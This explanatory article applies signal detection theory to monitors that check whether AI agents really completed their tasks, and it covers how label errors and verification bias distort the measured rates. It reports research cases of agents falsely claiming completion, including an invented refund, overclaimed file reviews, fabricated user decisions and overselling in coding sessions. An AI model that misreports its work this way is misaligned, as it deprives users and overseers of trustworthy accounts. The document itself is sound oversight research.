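# Signal detection analysis of monitors that judge whether an AI agent completed its task

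## What a success monitor does and the four outcomes of its verdict

A success monitor is a program, usually a language model or a small classifier, that checks an AI agent's report that its task is done and flags reports that look false. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or a computer. Its closing report can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer the reservation is updated and a refund of $686 is on its way to their card, while the database has no record of it. Nothing crashes and no error message appears. The customer assumes the matter is settled, and nobody notices the mistake until someone checks for the money.

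A completion claim is an agent's statement that its task is done. It can be a sentence to a customer or an entry in a status field. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. A completion claim is a true completion if the task was done and a false completion if it was not. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, suits the monitor's job well. The signal to detect is a false completion.

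The monitor usually reads the trajectory, the record of one agent run. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) writes the trajectory of a web agent as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is what the browser showed, each a is an action and each r is the agent's reasoning for that action. Some monitors can also inspect the files and databases that the agent left behind, which matters when the trajectory looks fine. In one case from *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent on an Android emulator had to record one video but recorded three clips and reported success. A model that looked at the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did an automatically written checking script. A monitor that read the phone's media store found the extra clips and rejected the claim.

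Success monitors (also called judges, verifiers, evaluators and reward models in the literature) work in three settings. The first is live operation, where they decide whether an agent may stop. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a command that lets the user set a completion condition. After each turn, a separate small model reads the condition and the conversation and returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent goes back to work. The small model runs no commands and opens no files, so it depends on what the agent has put into the conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar grader that compares the output with a rubric the user wrote. It works in its own context window, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence the grade.

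Benchmarks use monitors to score agents because a hand-written checker takes engineering effort for every new task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, warn that a judge that misclassifies even 10–15% of trajectories can shift agent rankings substantially. Developers also use verdicts in training, as the reward in reinforcement learning or as a filter that picks which runs a model should learn from. A failed run that the filter wrongly accepts becomes an example for the model to imitate. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, say that bad verification corrupts both benchmarks and training data, and that the damage compounds.

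### The two-by-two table

Suppose agents make 1,000 completion claims and 70 of them are false. This matches the 7% share in Advani's customer-service data, which contain 616 false completions and 8,146 successful runs. Suppose also that the monitor flags 80% of the false completions and passes 90% of the true ones. Comparing the monitor's verdicts with the reference labels, which the tester treats as the truth, gives four counts.

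| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False completion** | 56 hits | 14 misses | 70 |
| **True completion** | 93 false alarms | 837 correct passes | 930 |
| **Total** | 149 | 851 | 1,000 |

All the usual rates come from these cells.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of completion claims that are false | 70 / 1,000 | 0.07 |
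| Sensitivity (hit rate) | share of false completions that the monitor flags | 56 / 70 | 0.80 |
| Miss rate | share of false completions that it passes | 14 / 70 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | share of true completions that it passes | 837 / 930 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate | share of true completions that it flags | 93 / 930 | 0.10 |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged claims that are false completions | 56 / 149 | 0.38 |
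| Negative predictive value | share of passed claims that are true completions | 837 / 851 | 0.98 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity plus specificity minus one | 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (56 + 837) / 1,000 | 0.893 |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the table. If agents became more honest and only 20 claims in 1,000 were false, both could stay the same, provided the remaining false completions were no harder to spot. The predictive values would change because each is calculated from a column, which mixes the two rows. They are also what a person acting on a verdict wants to know. Here, a little more than a third of flagged claims are false completions, even though the monitor is right about 80% of false completions and 90% of true ones.

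Accuracy is a poor measure of a success monitor, although people tend to quote it first. A monitor that passes every claim without reading it is right about all 930 true completions and wrong about the 70 false ones, so its accuracy is 93%. The working monitor's accuracy is 89.3%. An operator choosing by accuracy would therefore prefer the monitor that passes everything, even though it has a sensitivity of zero and never finds a missing refund.

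Compared with "pass everything", each hit adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one. The working monitor makes 56 hits and 93 false alarms, so it gets 37 fewer verdicts right in 1,000. It would match the 93% only if false alarms fell to 56, which requires a specificity of about 0.94. A monitor beats "pass everything" on accuracy only when more than half of its flags are correct. That condition is hard to meet when false completions are rare, and it is arbitrary because accuracy counts a lost refund and an unnecessary second look as equally bad.

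Youden's J avoids this defect. It is zero for a monitor that passes everything or flags everything, and one for a perfect monitor. It still weights sensitivity and specificity equally, regardless of how much harm each type of error does.

A test of a success monitor needs both true and false claims of completion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why with a memory experiment. A participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw it" every time. The participant scores 100%, but could either have an excellent memory or be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. Similarly, a monitor tested only on false completions could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every claim it receives.

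### Overlapping evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that the monitor reduces its evidence to one number, the degree to which a claim looks false. Sometimes this number is explicit. For example, Advani asked language models for a yes-or-no verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1, then converted the answer into a suspicion score, which was the confidence if the verdict was "not completed" and one minus the confidence if it was "completed". False completions should score higher on average, but the two groups overlap because some false completions have tidy trajectories and some true ones have messy trajectories full of retries. A threshold on the score turns it into a verdict. Lowering the threshold catches more false completions but also flags more true ones, and raising it does the reverse. Sun and colleagues tested a judge that rates runs from 1 to 5 and accepts those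 rated 4 or higher. Accepting only 5s would turn some misses into hits and some correct passes into false alarms. Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires evidence that separates the groups better, so the theory uses one measure for how well the groups are separated (discriminability, or d′) and another for where the threshold is placed (the criterion, c).

Signal detection theory has roots in engineering and psychology. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, dates the earliest papers to 1954 and traces the theory to the mathematics of signals in noisy channels, such as a radar display where a faint blip may be an aircraft or only noise. The psychological roots go back to 1860, when Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lifting to the next. A wrong comparison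 can therefore result from noise in the nervous system rather than a guess. Wixted follows this idea through Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s to the early 1950s, when psychophysics and statistics converged on the modern theory. David Green and John Swets summarised the early work in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Researchers in diagnostic medicine began using the same analysis to assess tests in the 1970s and 1980s.

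In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate and "specificity" means the share of healthy patients whom a test clears. The table above uses these meanings. Psychologists often use "sensitivity" to mean d′, which is a different quantity. A monitor can raise its hit rate to 100% by flagging everything, but doing so doesn't increase its d′.

### Converting papers that count success as the positive class

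Much of the research on agent monitors uses the opposite convention and counts a successful trajectory as the positive. Wang and colleagues state this explicitly, and Sun, Lù, Rosset and their colleagues count the same way. The convention suits someone who wants to collect good runs, but it makes a "false positive" an accepted failure, which is a miss when the false completion is the signal. Some papers need no conversion. Advani treats false success as the class to detect, and *E-valuator* (2025) defines a false alarm as flagging a successful trajectory as unsuccessful.

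| Success as the positive class | False completion as the signal |
|---|---|
| True positive | Correct pass |
| False positive | Miss |
| False negative | False alarm |
| True negative | Hit |
| False positive rate | Miss rate (1 − sensitivity) |
| False negative rate | False alarm rate (1 − specificity) |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Specificity |
| True negative rate | Sensitivity |
| Precision | Negative predictive value |
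| Accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden's J | Unchanged |

The table has no row for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because the F1 for successes cannot be converted into the F1 for false completions without the underlying counts. The F1 for successes combines negative predictive value with specificity.

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with the evaluators from two earlier projects, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 web trajectories with human labels. Their figures show how much the change of convention alters the impression the results give.

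| Monitor (underlying model) | False positive rate, as printed | False negative rate, as printed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The Universal Verifier almost never misses a failure, but it flags about a third of the good runs. A reader who takes "false positive" to mean a false alarm would wrongly conclude that it almost never raises one. If the same rates held for the 1,000 claims above, it would catch 69 of the 70 false completions and raise about 298 false alarms. That may be a good tradeoff for picking training examples, since losing a good run matters little when there are plenty of others. It seems worse when a person has to check each flag.

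Papers that print only precision and recall need one more step. Lù and colleagues made precision their main metric because they had in mind fine-tuning on the runs that a judge passes, where an accepted failure does direct harm. Their best language-model judge reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. That is a negative predictive value of 0.70. To get from there to the miss rate, the reader also needs the share of runs that succeeded. Call that share s, precision P and recall R. Successful runs that the judge passes make up sR of the total, and failed runs that it passes must then make up sR(1 − P)/P. Dividing by the share of failed runs gives

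miss rate = sR(1 − P) / (P(1 − s)).

Sun and colleagues' results for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, provide a check on the formula. The agent succeeded in 44.3% of runs, and the monitor had a precision of 0.803 and a recall of 0.713. With these values, the formula gives a miss rate of 0.139, which matches the 13.9% that the paper reports as the false positive rate.

Some monitors can also abstain. Sun and colleagues' monitor does so when its evidence is inconclusive, which happened in 18–30% of runs in their live tests. They score each abstention as a "fail" verdict, so it counts as a flag in the two-by-two table. This scoring raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and a user who let the undecided claims through would see different rates.

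Relabelling cannot fix one weakness in the conversion, which is that these papers mostly test monitors on all failed runs, including those in which the agent admitted that it could not do the task. Such failures are easier to spot because the agent reports them in its closing message. Advani found that the study's language-model judges tended to rate admitted failures as more failure-like than false completions under every prompt tried on the customer-service data. Sun and colleagues' results suggest a similar difference. Their false positive rates imply that the monitor rejected between 86% and 95% of failed runs, depending on the environment, but it rejected only about 80% of false completion reports. The comparison is rough because the second figure uses a subset of the Android runs. Even so, a sensitivity converted from a mixed set of failures is probably too high for false completions.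 An agent's failure rate is also not the base rate of false claims, because it includes admitted failures.

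## Deciding what counts as false completion and labelling it

Every rate in the two-by-two table depends on the reference labels, so the tester has to decide what "done" means before testing a monitor. The tester can compare the agent's claim with the final state of the environment, with the transcript of what the agent said and did, or with what a reasonable user would accept. These standards often give different labels for the same run, so the same monitor can score well under one standard and badly under another.

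### What to compare the claim with

Benchmarks usually score a run by its final state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates conversations between a customer and an agent, then compares the database with a goal state that annotators wrote in advance. A persuasive closing message can't change the result, but a run that ends in a false claim can still pass. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the airline's rules. The agent does nothing and replies that it has cancelled the ticket. The database matches the goal state, so the run passes.

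Other failures show up only in the transcript. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 security tests in which the only way to get a secret code was to break limits the client had set. In 46 runs the agent broke the limits and saw the code but never submitted it. A script that checked for a submitted code recorded these runs as ordinary failures.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two standards on 2,160 runs from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. A language-model judge that read the transcript agreed with the benchmark's check of the final state on only 56.2% of runs, although it repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and failed only 17 that the state check passed. In one run, the judge passed an agent that had cancelled a reservation against the airline's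 policy and ended the conversation politely. A tester who used this judge to produce reference labels would have counted most of the runs that failed the state check as successes.

Im and a product manager from the same company also labelled 120 of the runs by hand, without seeing any automatic verdict. They answered three questions about each run. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for whether the agent handled the request correctly, 0.48 for whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone, and only 0.31 for whether it followed the policy. The last figure comes from a second attempt, after the two had met to agree on what compliance meant. An overall judgment of whether the agent followed the policy is therefore a weak basis for a reference label. Im suggests turning each clause of the policy into a condition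 that a program can check against the trajectory.

Rosset and colleagues use the third standard and ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that a user who wants a restaurant table is flexible about the booking site unless the request says otherwise, and that nobody minds if the agent rounds $5.95 to $6. But a user would object if the agent bought a warranty without asking. This standard covers details that no goal state specifies, but the labeller has to guess what the user cares about. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is taking place. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an answer that leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City is good enough.

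For most tasks, it seems best to start from the final state, check the agent's closing message against it, and, only where the request left something open, ask what a reasonable user would accept. Policy breaches on the way to a correct result can have a separate label.

### Blocked tasks, partial success and unclear claims

It helps to label the agent's claim and the state of the task separately. For several awkward cases, Rosset and colleagues give rules for deciding whether the task is done. The last column of the table below adds what the agent claimed.

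| What happened | Task done? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall blocks the agent, which reports the problem | No | No completion claim |
| A login wall blocks the agent, which says the task is done | No | False completion |
| The agent gets round an obstacle, delivers a correct result from another source and says it is done | Yes | True completion |
| The agent buys the right product, adds an unrequested warranty and says it is done | No | False completion |
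| The agent stops before payment because it has no permission to pay, and says it has gone as far as it may | Yes | True completion |
| The agent stops before payment although the user allowed it to pay, and says it is done | No | False completion |
| The request lacks a necessary detail and the agent asks for it | Yes | No completion claim yet |

An agent that reports a login wall has admitted its failure, so its run doesn't belong among the false completions.

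Partial success is harder to label. Rosset and colleagues give each run a second score for how well the agent carried out the steps, calculated as points earned divided by points available, and count 0.8 or more as a success. Their annotators agreed less on this score (κ of 0.36) than on whether the task was done (0.57), so partial credit makes a noisy reference label. The agent's closing message is often enough to decide the label anyway. If an agent books a flight but can't add a bag, it makes a false claim if it says everything is booked, but not if it reports the missing bag.

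Some closing messages don't make clear whether the agent is claiming to have finished the task. "I've submitted your cancellation request" could mean that the reservation is cancelled or that someone still has to approve the cancellation. Labellers can put such messages in a separate category, and the tester can then calculate the monitor's rates with and without them. Dropping them would probably make the monitor look better than it is, because messages that confuse people are likely to be hard for a model too.

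### Errors in programmatic checks

Programmatic checks are inexpensive and consistent, but they can reject valid solutions. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, audited the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed every run that the scripts passed and found no mistakes. Two annotators also reviewed the runs that the scripts failed. One judged 37 of them successful and the other 35, with 34 in common. The scripts had passed the agent on 55.9% of 361 tasks and failed it on the other 159, so about 34 of those failures, or a fifth, were successes.

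The causes were mundane. One task was to change Chrome's language to Korean, and the script didn't accept a solution that used shell commands. Another was to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent named it "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the list of accepted names had only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". A third was to add a column to a table that already had columns A and B. The agent used column D, but the script checked only column C.

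Checks can also pass an agent that did not do the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, and doing nothing leaves the database in the right state for those. An agent that returns only empty responses never claims completion, so it wouldn't be included in a test of a success monitor. But an agent that did nothing on one of these tasks and claimed to have changed a ticket would be included, and the check would label its claim true.

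Coding benchmarks have a related problem, because a patch can pass the unit tests without fixing the bug. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found that in seven of them, a pass doesn't reliably mean that the agent did the task. For checks of the final state, they recommend that the goal include every state that would count as success and that the check also cover parts of the environment the agent had no reason to change.

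Im's hand labels suggest that errors in both directions can be common. With the 120 labelled runs weighted to represent all 2,160, the state check failed about a fifth of the runs that the annotators thought the agent had handled correctly, and passed about a sixth of those they thought it hadn't. Some of these disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes, since they didn't see the goal state.

### Errors in human labels

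People make mistakes on long trajectories as well. Wang and colleagues had nine graduate students label 931 runs by phone agents, with two to four students on each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators label 106 web runs, with two people on each, and the pairs agreed on 79.6% of them.

Rosset and colleagues then showed the annotators the verdict and reasoning of their Universal Verifier, which checks screenshots against a rubric. The annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the run looked fine at first, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the filtered results.

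That example is a plain correction, but others may be deference to a confident explanation. The study can't distinguish the two because it showed no annotators deliberately wrong reasoning. The difference matters because the verifier scored much better against the revised labels. It flagged 62% of successful runs when judged against the annotators' first, blind labels and 35% when judged against the revised ones, and its κ with the annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues' main finding, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, rests on the revised labels. On the blind labels it did worse than a second person, with a κ of 0.39 against 0.57. Testers who show a monitor's reasoning to annotators should collect blind labels first and report both sets of results.

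Published labels can also be wrong, or at least follow a different standard. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team re-read 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators labelled as successes and judged that 8 were failures. In one, the agent was asked to find the item whose image was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 14% to 44%. The expert applied the team's own guidelines, so some of the eight disagreements may reflect a stricter definition of success. Nobody re-read the runs labelled as failures in the same way, so the error rate in the other direction is unknown.

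Having more annotators helps show which labels are uncertain. Caldwell and colleagues tested a language-model judge on 100 runs that five people had labelled for breaches of the client's limits. All five agreed on 68 runs, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. Measured against the majority label, its specificity was only 65.4%, but eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two annotators had also flagged. Reporting unanimous and contested runs separately gives readers a much better idea of what the judge gets wrong.

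### How label errors change a monitor's scores

When false completions are rare, a small error rate in the labels can make a monitor's sensitivity look much lower than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 completion claims, 70 were false and 930 were true. If the labeller wrongly marks 5% of the true completions as false, that adds 46.5 claims on average, and the test set now has 116.5 supposed false completions. A perfect monitor flags the 70 real ones and passes the others, so its apparent sensitivity is 70 / 116.5, or about 60%.

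If π is the base rate and a is the share of true completions that the labeller marks as false, a perfect monitor's apparent sensitivity is

π / (π + (1 − π)a).

To keep the perfect monitor's apparent sensitivity above 95% at a base rate of 7%, a must be below about 0.4%. Few of the labelling methods above come close to that. The opposite mistake does far less harm here. If the labeller marks 5% of the false completions as true, the monitor's apparent sensitivity stays at 100% and its apparent specificity falls only to 99.6%.

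Cui and colleagues' audit shows the same effect in real data. They scored their monitor, which can inspect the desktop as well as read the trajectory, against the scripts' labels and then, changing nothing else, against the labels their annotators had corrected. With failed runs as the signal, the sensitivity calculated from their figures is about 69% against the scripts and 89% against the corrected labels, while specificity rises only from 94.4% to 95.2%.

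Label errors can also make a monitor look better than it is. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged the same 46.5 true completions that were mislabelled, it would appear perfect even though two in five of its flags were wrong. Such shared errors are a real risk when the annotators and the monitor read the same transcript, and a greater risk when a language model wrote the labels.

Re-checking only the claims where the monitor and the label disagree saves work but biases the estimates. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for testing without a perfect reference, calls this discrepancy analysis and warns of the bias. Re-checking can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but it misses the mistakes that the monitor and labeller share. In the example, it would be safer to re-check all of the roughly 117 claims labelled "false", regardless of the monitor's verdict,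 and a random sample of the rest.

### Labelling passed claims as well as flagged ones

In live operation, people mostly review the claims that a monitor flags. If only those claims are labelled, the tester never sees the false completions that the monitor missed. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so nobody knows how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

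Reviewers can fix this by labelling a random sample of the passed claims and weighting each one to represent the unlabelled passed claims too. The earlier monitor, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, flagged 149 of 1,000 claims and passed 851. If reviewers label all the flagged claims and a random tenth of the passed ones, they find 56 hits, 93 false alarms and, on average, 1.4 misses and 83.7 correct passes. The raw counts wrongly give a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 47%. Multiplying the misses and correct passes by ten restores the correct values of 80% and 90%.

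Begg and Greenes published this kind of correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the method as taking the proportions with and without the condition among cases that have a reference result and applying them to the cases that don't. For a monitor, this works if the labelled passed claims resemble the unlabelled ones. Random sampling ensures this, apart from chance differences, but relying on customer complaints doesn't, because they bring in the misses that somebody noticed.

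Caldwell and colleagues used this design to audit their judge on fresh runs. The judge had flagged 331 runs and passed 882. They drew 50 from each group, and an expert labelled all 100 without knowing the judge's verdicts.

| Judge's verdict | All runs | Sample | Breaches in sample | Estimated breaches | Estimated runs within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 331 | 50 | 36 | 238 | 93 |
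| Passed | 882 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 882 |

Weighting the sample to match the full set gives the judge a specificity of 882 / 975, or 90.5%. The unweighted figure is 78%, since the judge correctly passed 50 of the 64 sampled runs that stayed within the limits. That figure is too low because passed runs were much more common in the full set than in the sample. The share of flags that were correct, 72%, needs no adjustment because it is calculated from flagged runs only.

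The estimated sensitivity is 100%, since the expert found no breach among the 50 passed runs checked. But zero out of 50 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a breach rate of up to about 6% among passed runs. At that upper limit, about 51 of all 882 passed runs would contain missed breaches, and sensitivity would be about 82%.

Weighting can't make up for a shortage of misses in the sample, the weakness that the prostate paper's title refers to. In the example with a random tenth of passed claims, there is a 23% chance that the sample contains none of the 14 misses, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. With one miss in the sample the estimate would be 85%, and with three it would be 65%. Reviewers can improve the estimate by labelling more passed claims, particularly those that scored just below the monitor's threshold. They still have to draw at random within each band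 of scores and weight each band by its size.

### When no label is reliable

When a tester has several fallible checks but no trustworthy label, latent-class models can estimate the truth from how the checks agree. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* describes the best-known version, by Hui and Walter, which needs two tests and two populations. For success monitors, the tests could be two monitors, and the populations could be the completion claims of two agents.

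Each claim gets one of four combinations of verdicts, such as a flag from both monitors. The four shares have to add up to one, so each agent supplies three independent figures and two agents supply six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. For agent i, the share of claims that both monitors flag should be

Se₁Se₂πᵢ + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − πᵢ),

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and πᵢ is the agent's base rate. Similar equations cover the other combinations, and together they can be solved for the unknowns.

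The model assumes that the two agents have different base rates, that each monitor is equally accurate on both agents, and that the monitors' errors are independent given whether a claim is true. The equal-accuracy assumption fails if one agent writes more convincing false reports than the other. Independence is doubtful for any two language models that read the same transcript, because a tidy trajectory can mislead both. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests often violate this assumption when they work in similar ways, and that ignoring the dependence biases the estimates. If two monitors miss the same false completions, the model tends to overestimate both sensitivities because it attributes their agreement to accuracy.

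Pairing a transcript judge with a check of the final state would make shared mistakes less likely. But Im's results suggest that the two can measure different things, and then there is no single hidden label for the model to estimate. Having people carefully check a random sample of claims against the environment requires fewer assumptions, even if the sample is small.

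## Estimating how often agents falsely claim completion

The base rate is the share of completion claims that are false, and published studies rarely report it. They usually divide the number of false completions by the number of runs or failures, which can give a very different figure. For example, Advani's customer-service data cover 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight model families, and 616 of those runs ended in a false completion.

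| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False completions | Share of runs | Share of failed runs | Share of completion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 10% | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 11% | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 0.4% | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 6% | 36% | 7% |

The base rate for a monitor is the one in the last column, because the monitor judges only runs that end in a claim. The earlier monitor had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. An operator who mistook the 36% for the base rate would expect 82% of its flags to be correct, but only 38% would be.

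To convert one rate into another, let f be the share of runs that fail, q the share of failed runs that end in a completion claim, and t the share of successful runs that end in one. Then

base rate = fq / (fq + (1 − f)t).

The last column of the table assumes that t is 1. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs only, and some successful runs probably end without claiming completion, for instance when the agent correctly hands the customer to a human. If a fifth of successful runs did, the overall base rate would be 8.6%.

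The formula also shows why the share of failures in which an agent claims success is a poor way to compare agents. In Advani's data, that share runs from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. But if an agent with the 13% share failed 40% of its tasks and one with the 79% share failed 10%, both would have a base rate of about 8%.

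### Customer-service and personal-app tasks

Advani classified failed τ²-bench runs by checking the agent's last message against two lists of phrases. One list had claims of a completed action, such as "successfully" and "all set", and the other had admissions of failure and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A run counted as a false completion if the message matched only the first list, and as an admitted failure if it matched only the second. Runs whose message matched both or neither were counted as ambiguous.

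A human check of 200 runs confirmed 92 of 100 false completions and 91 of 100 admitted failures. It left out the 361 ambiguous messages, which are a bigger source of uncertainty. Removing 8% of the false completions would lower the base rate from 7.0% to 6.5%, but counting every ambiguous message as a false claim would raise it to 10.7%. The benchmark's check also adds uncertainty. Im's hand labels, also on τ²-bench runs, differed from its check of the final state in both directions, so some of the 616 runs counted as false completions may have been true ones, and some of the 8,146 successes may have been failures.

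The rate may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can also change the system and check whether the problem is gone, which may stop the agent from closing a case too early. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain and has only 15 false completions.

The rate is far higher on AppWorld. The claim there is the agent's status entry, so nobody has to interpret a message. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, and Advani excluded them because their status doesn't show how they assess themselves. The other two wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs, and it was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). They wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their completion claims were false.

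That figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, and about three-quarters of the runs with a status had failed. An operator also shouldn't copy the exclusion, because a monitor still has to judge the reports of an agent that always reports success.

The share of AppWorld failures that ended in a false claim fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. The base rate of false claims, whose denominator also includes successful runs, could still rise with difficulty because agents usually fail more of the hard tasks.

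### Reviews that agents leave unfinished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on long but feasible work. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models made up to 20 attempts at each task, for 1,140 runs in total.

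A program checked each transcript and counted a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. It classified each incomplete review as an explicit overclaim (the agent claimed to have read everything), an omission (the agent didn't mention the gap) or an admission of the gap.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). Of these runs, 409 were overclaims, 213 were omissions and 152 were admissions. The overclaims and omissions were misleading, and together they made up 80.4% of the 774 runs. In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In a typical omission, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully said that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had opened only 136 of them.

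If every complete review also counts as a completion claim, 409 of 775 claims were false, or 53%. Counting omissions as implied claims raises this to 622 of 988, or 63%. Including omissions can also change which agent looks better. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a full review outright, so only 31% of its claims were false, compared with 45% for Claude Fable 5. With omissions included, the rates are 78% for Grok-4.6 and 46% for Claude Fable 5. An operator whose users assume the work is complete unless told otherwise should include omissions.

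These rates do not predict how often agents falsely claim completion in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against generalising from the results. Their test for opening a file is lenient, though. Among runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and a stricter standard would make some of those completion claims false too. They also had the judging model assess every incomplete run eight times, and its verdicts were unanimous for 91% of those runs. This shows that the verdicts are consistent but does not establish that they are correct.

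Runs that falsely claimed to have read every file also missed more problems, though an agent could in principle skip files and still find them all. These runs missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file.

In another experiment on six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the agent to delegate work to subagents. The base rates below are calculated from their results and count omissions as claims.

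| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 runs | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |
| Misleading share of completion claims | 52% | 31% |

The delegating agent looks less honest when judged by its failures, but it finished more of its reviews, so a monitor would face a much lower base rate.

### Coding sessions with real users

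Benchmarks fix the tasks in advance, whereas *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) exam 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The behaviours studied included "overselling", or giving the user a better picture of the work than the transcript supports. A language model applied a written rubric to each session.

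| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Within SWE-chat, the estimated rate differs nineteenfold depending on how severe a case must be to count. Under Transluce's rubric, a case is severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to an agent's questions, and the agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a navigation link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it.

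The 1.8% is probably an underestimate. A second model tried to refute every severe verdict, and under the rubric, unknown consequences counted as not severe. Nobody ran a similar check for severe cases that the judge had missed. Guarding against false positives makes sense for a rare behaviour, since wrongly marking 1% of sessions as severe would account for more than half of a 1.8% rate.

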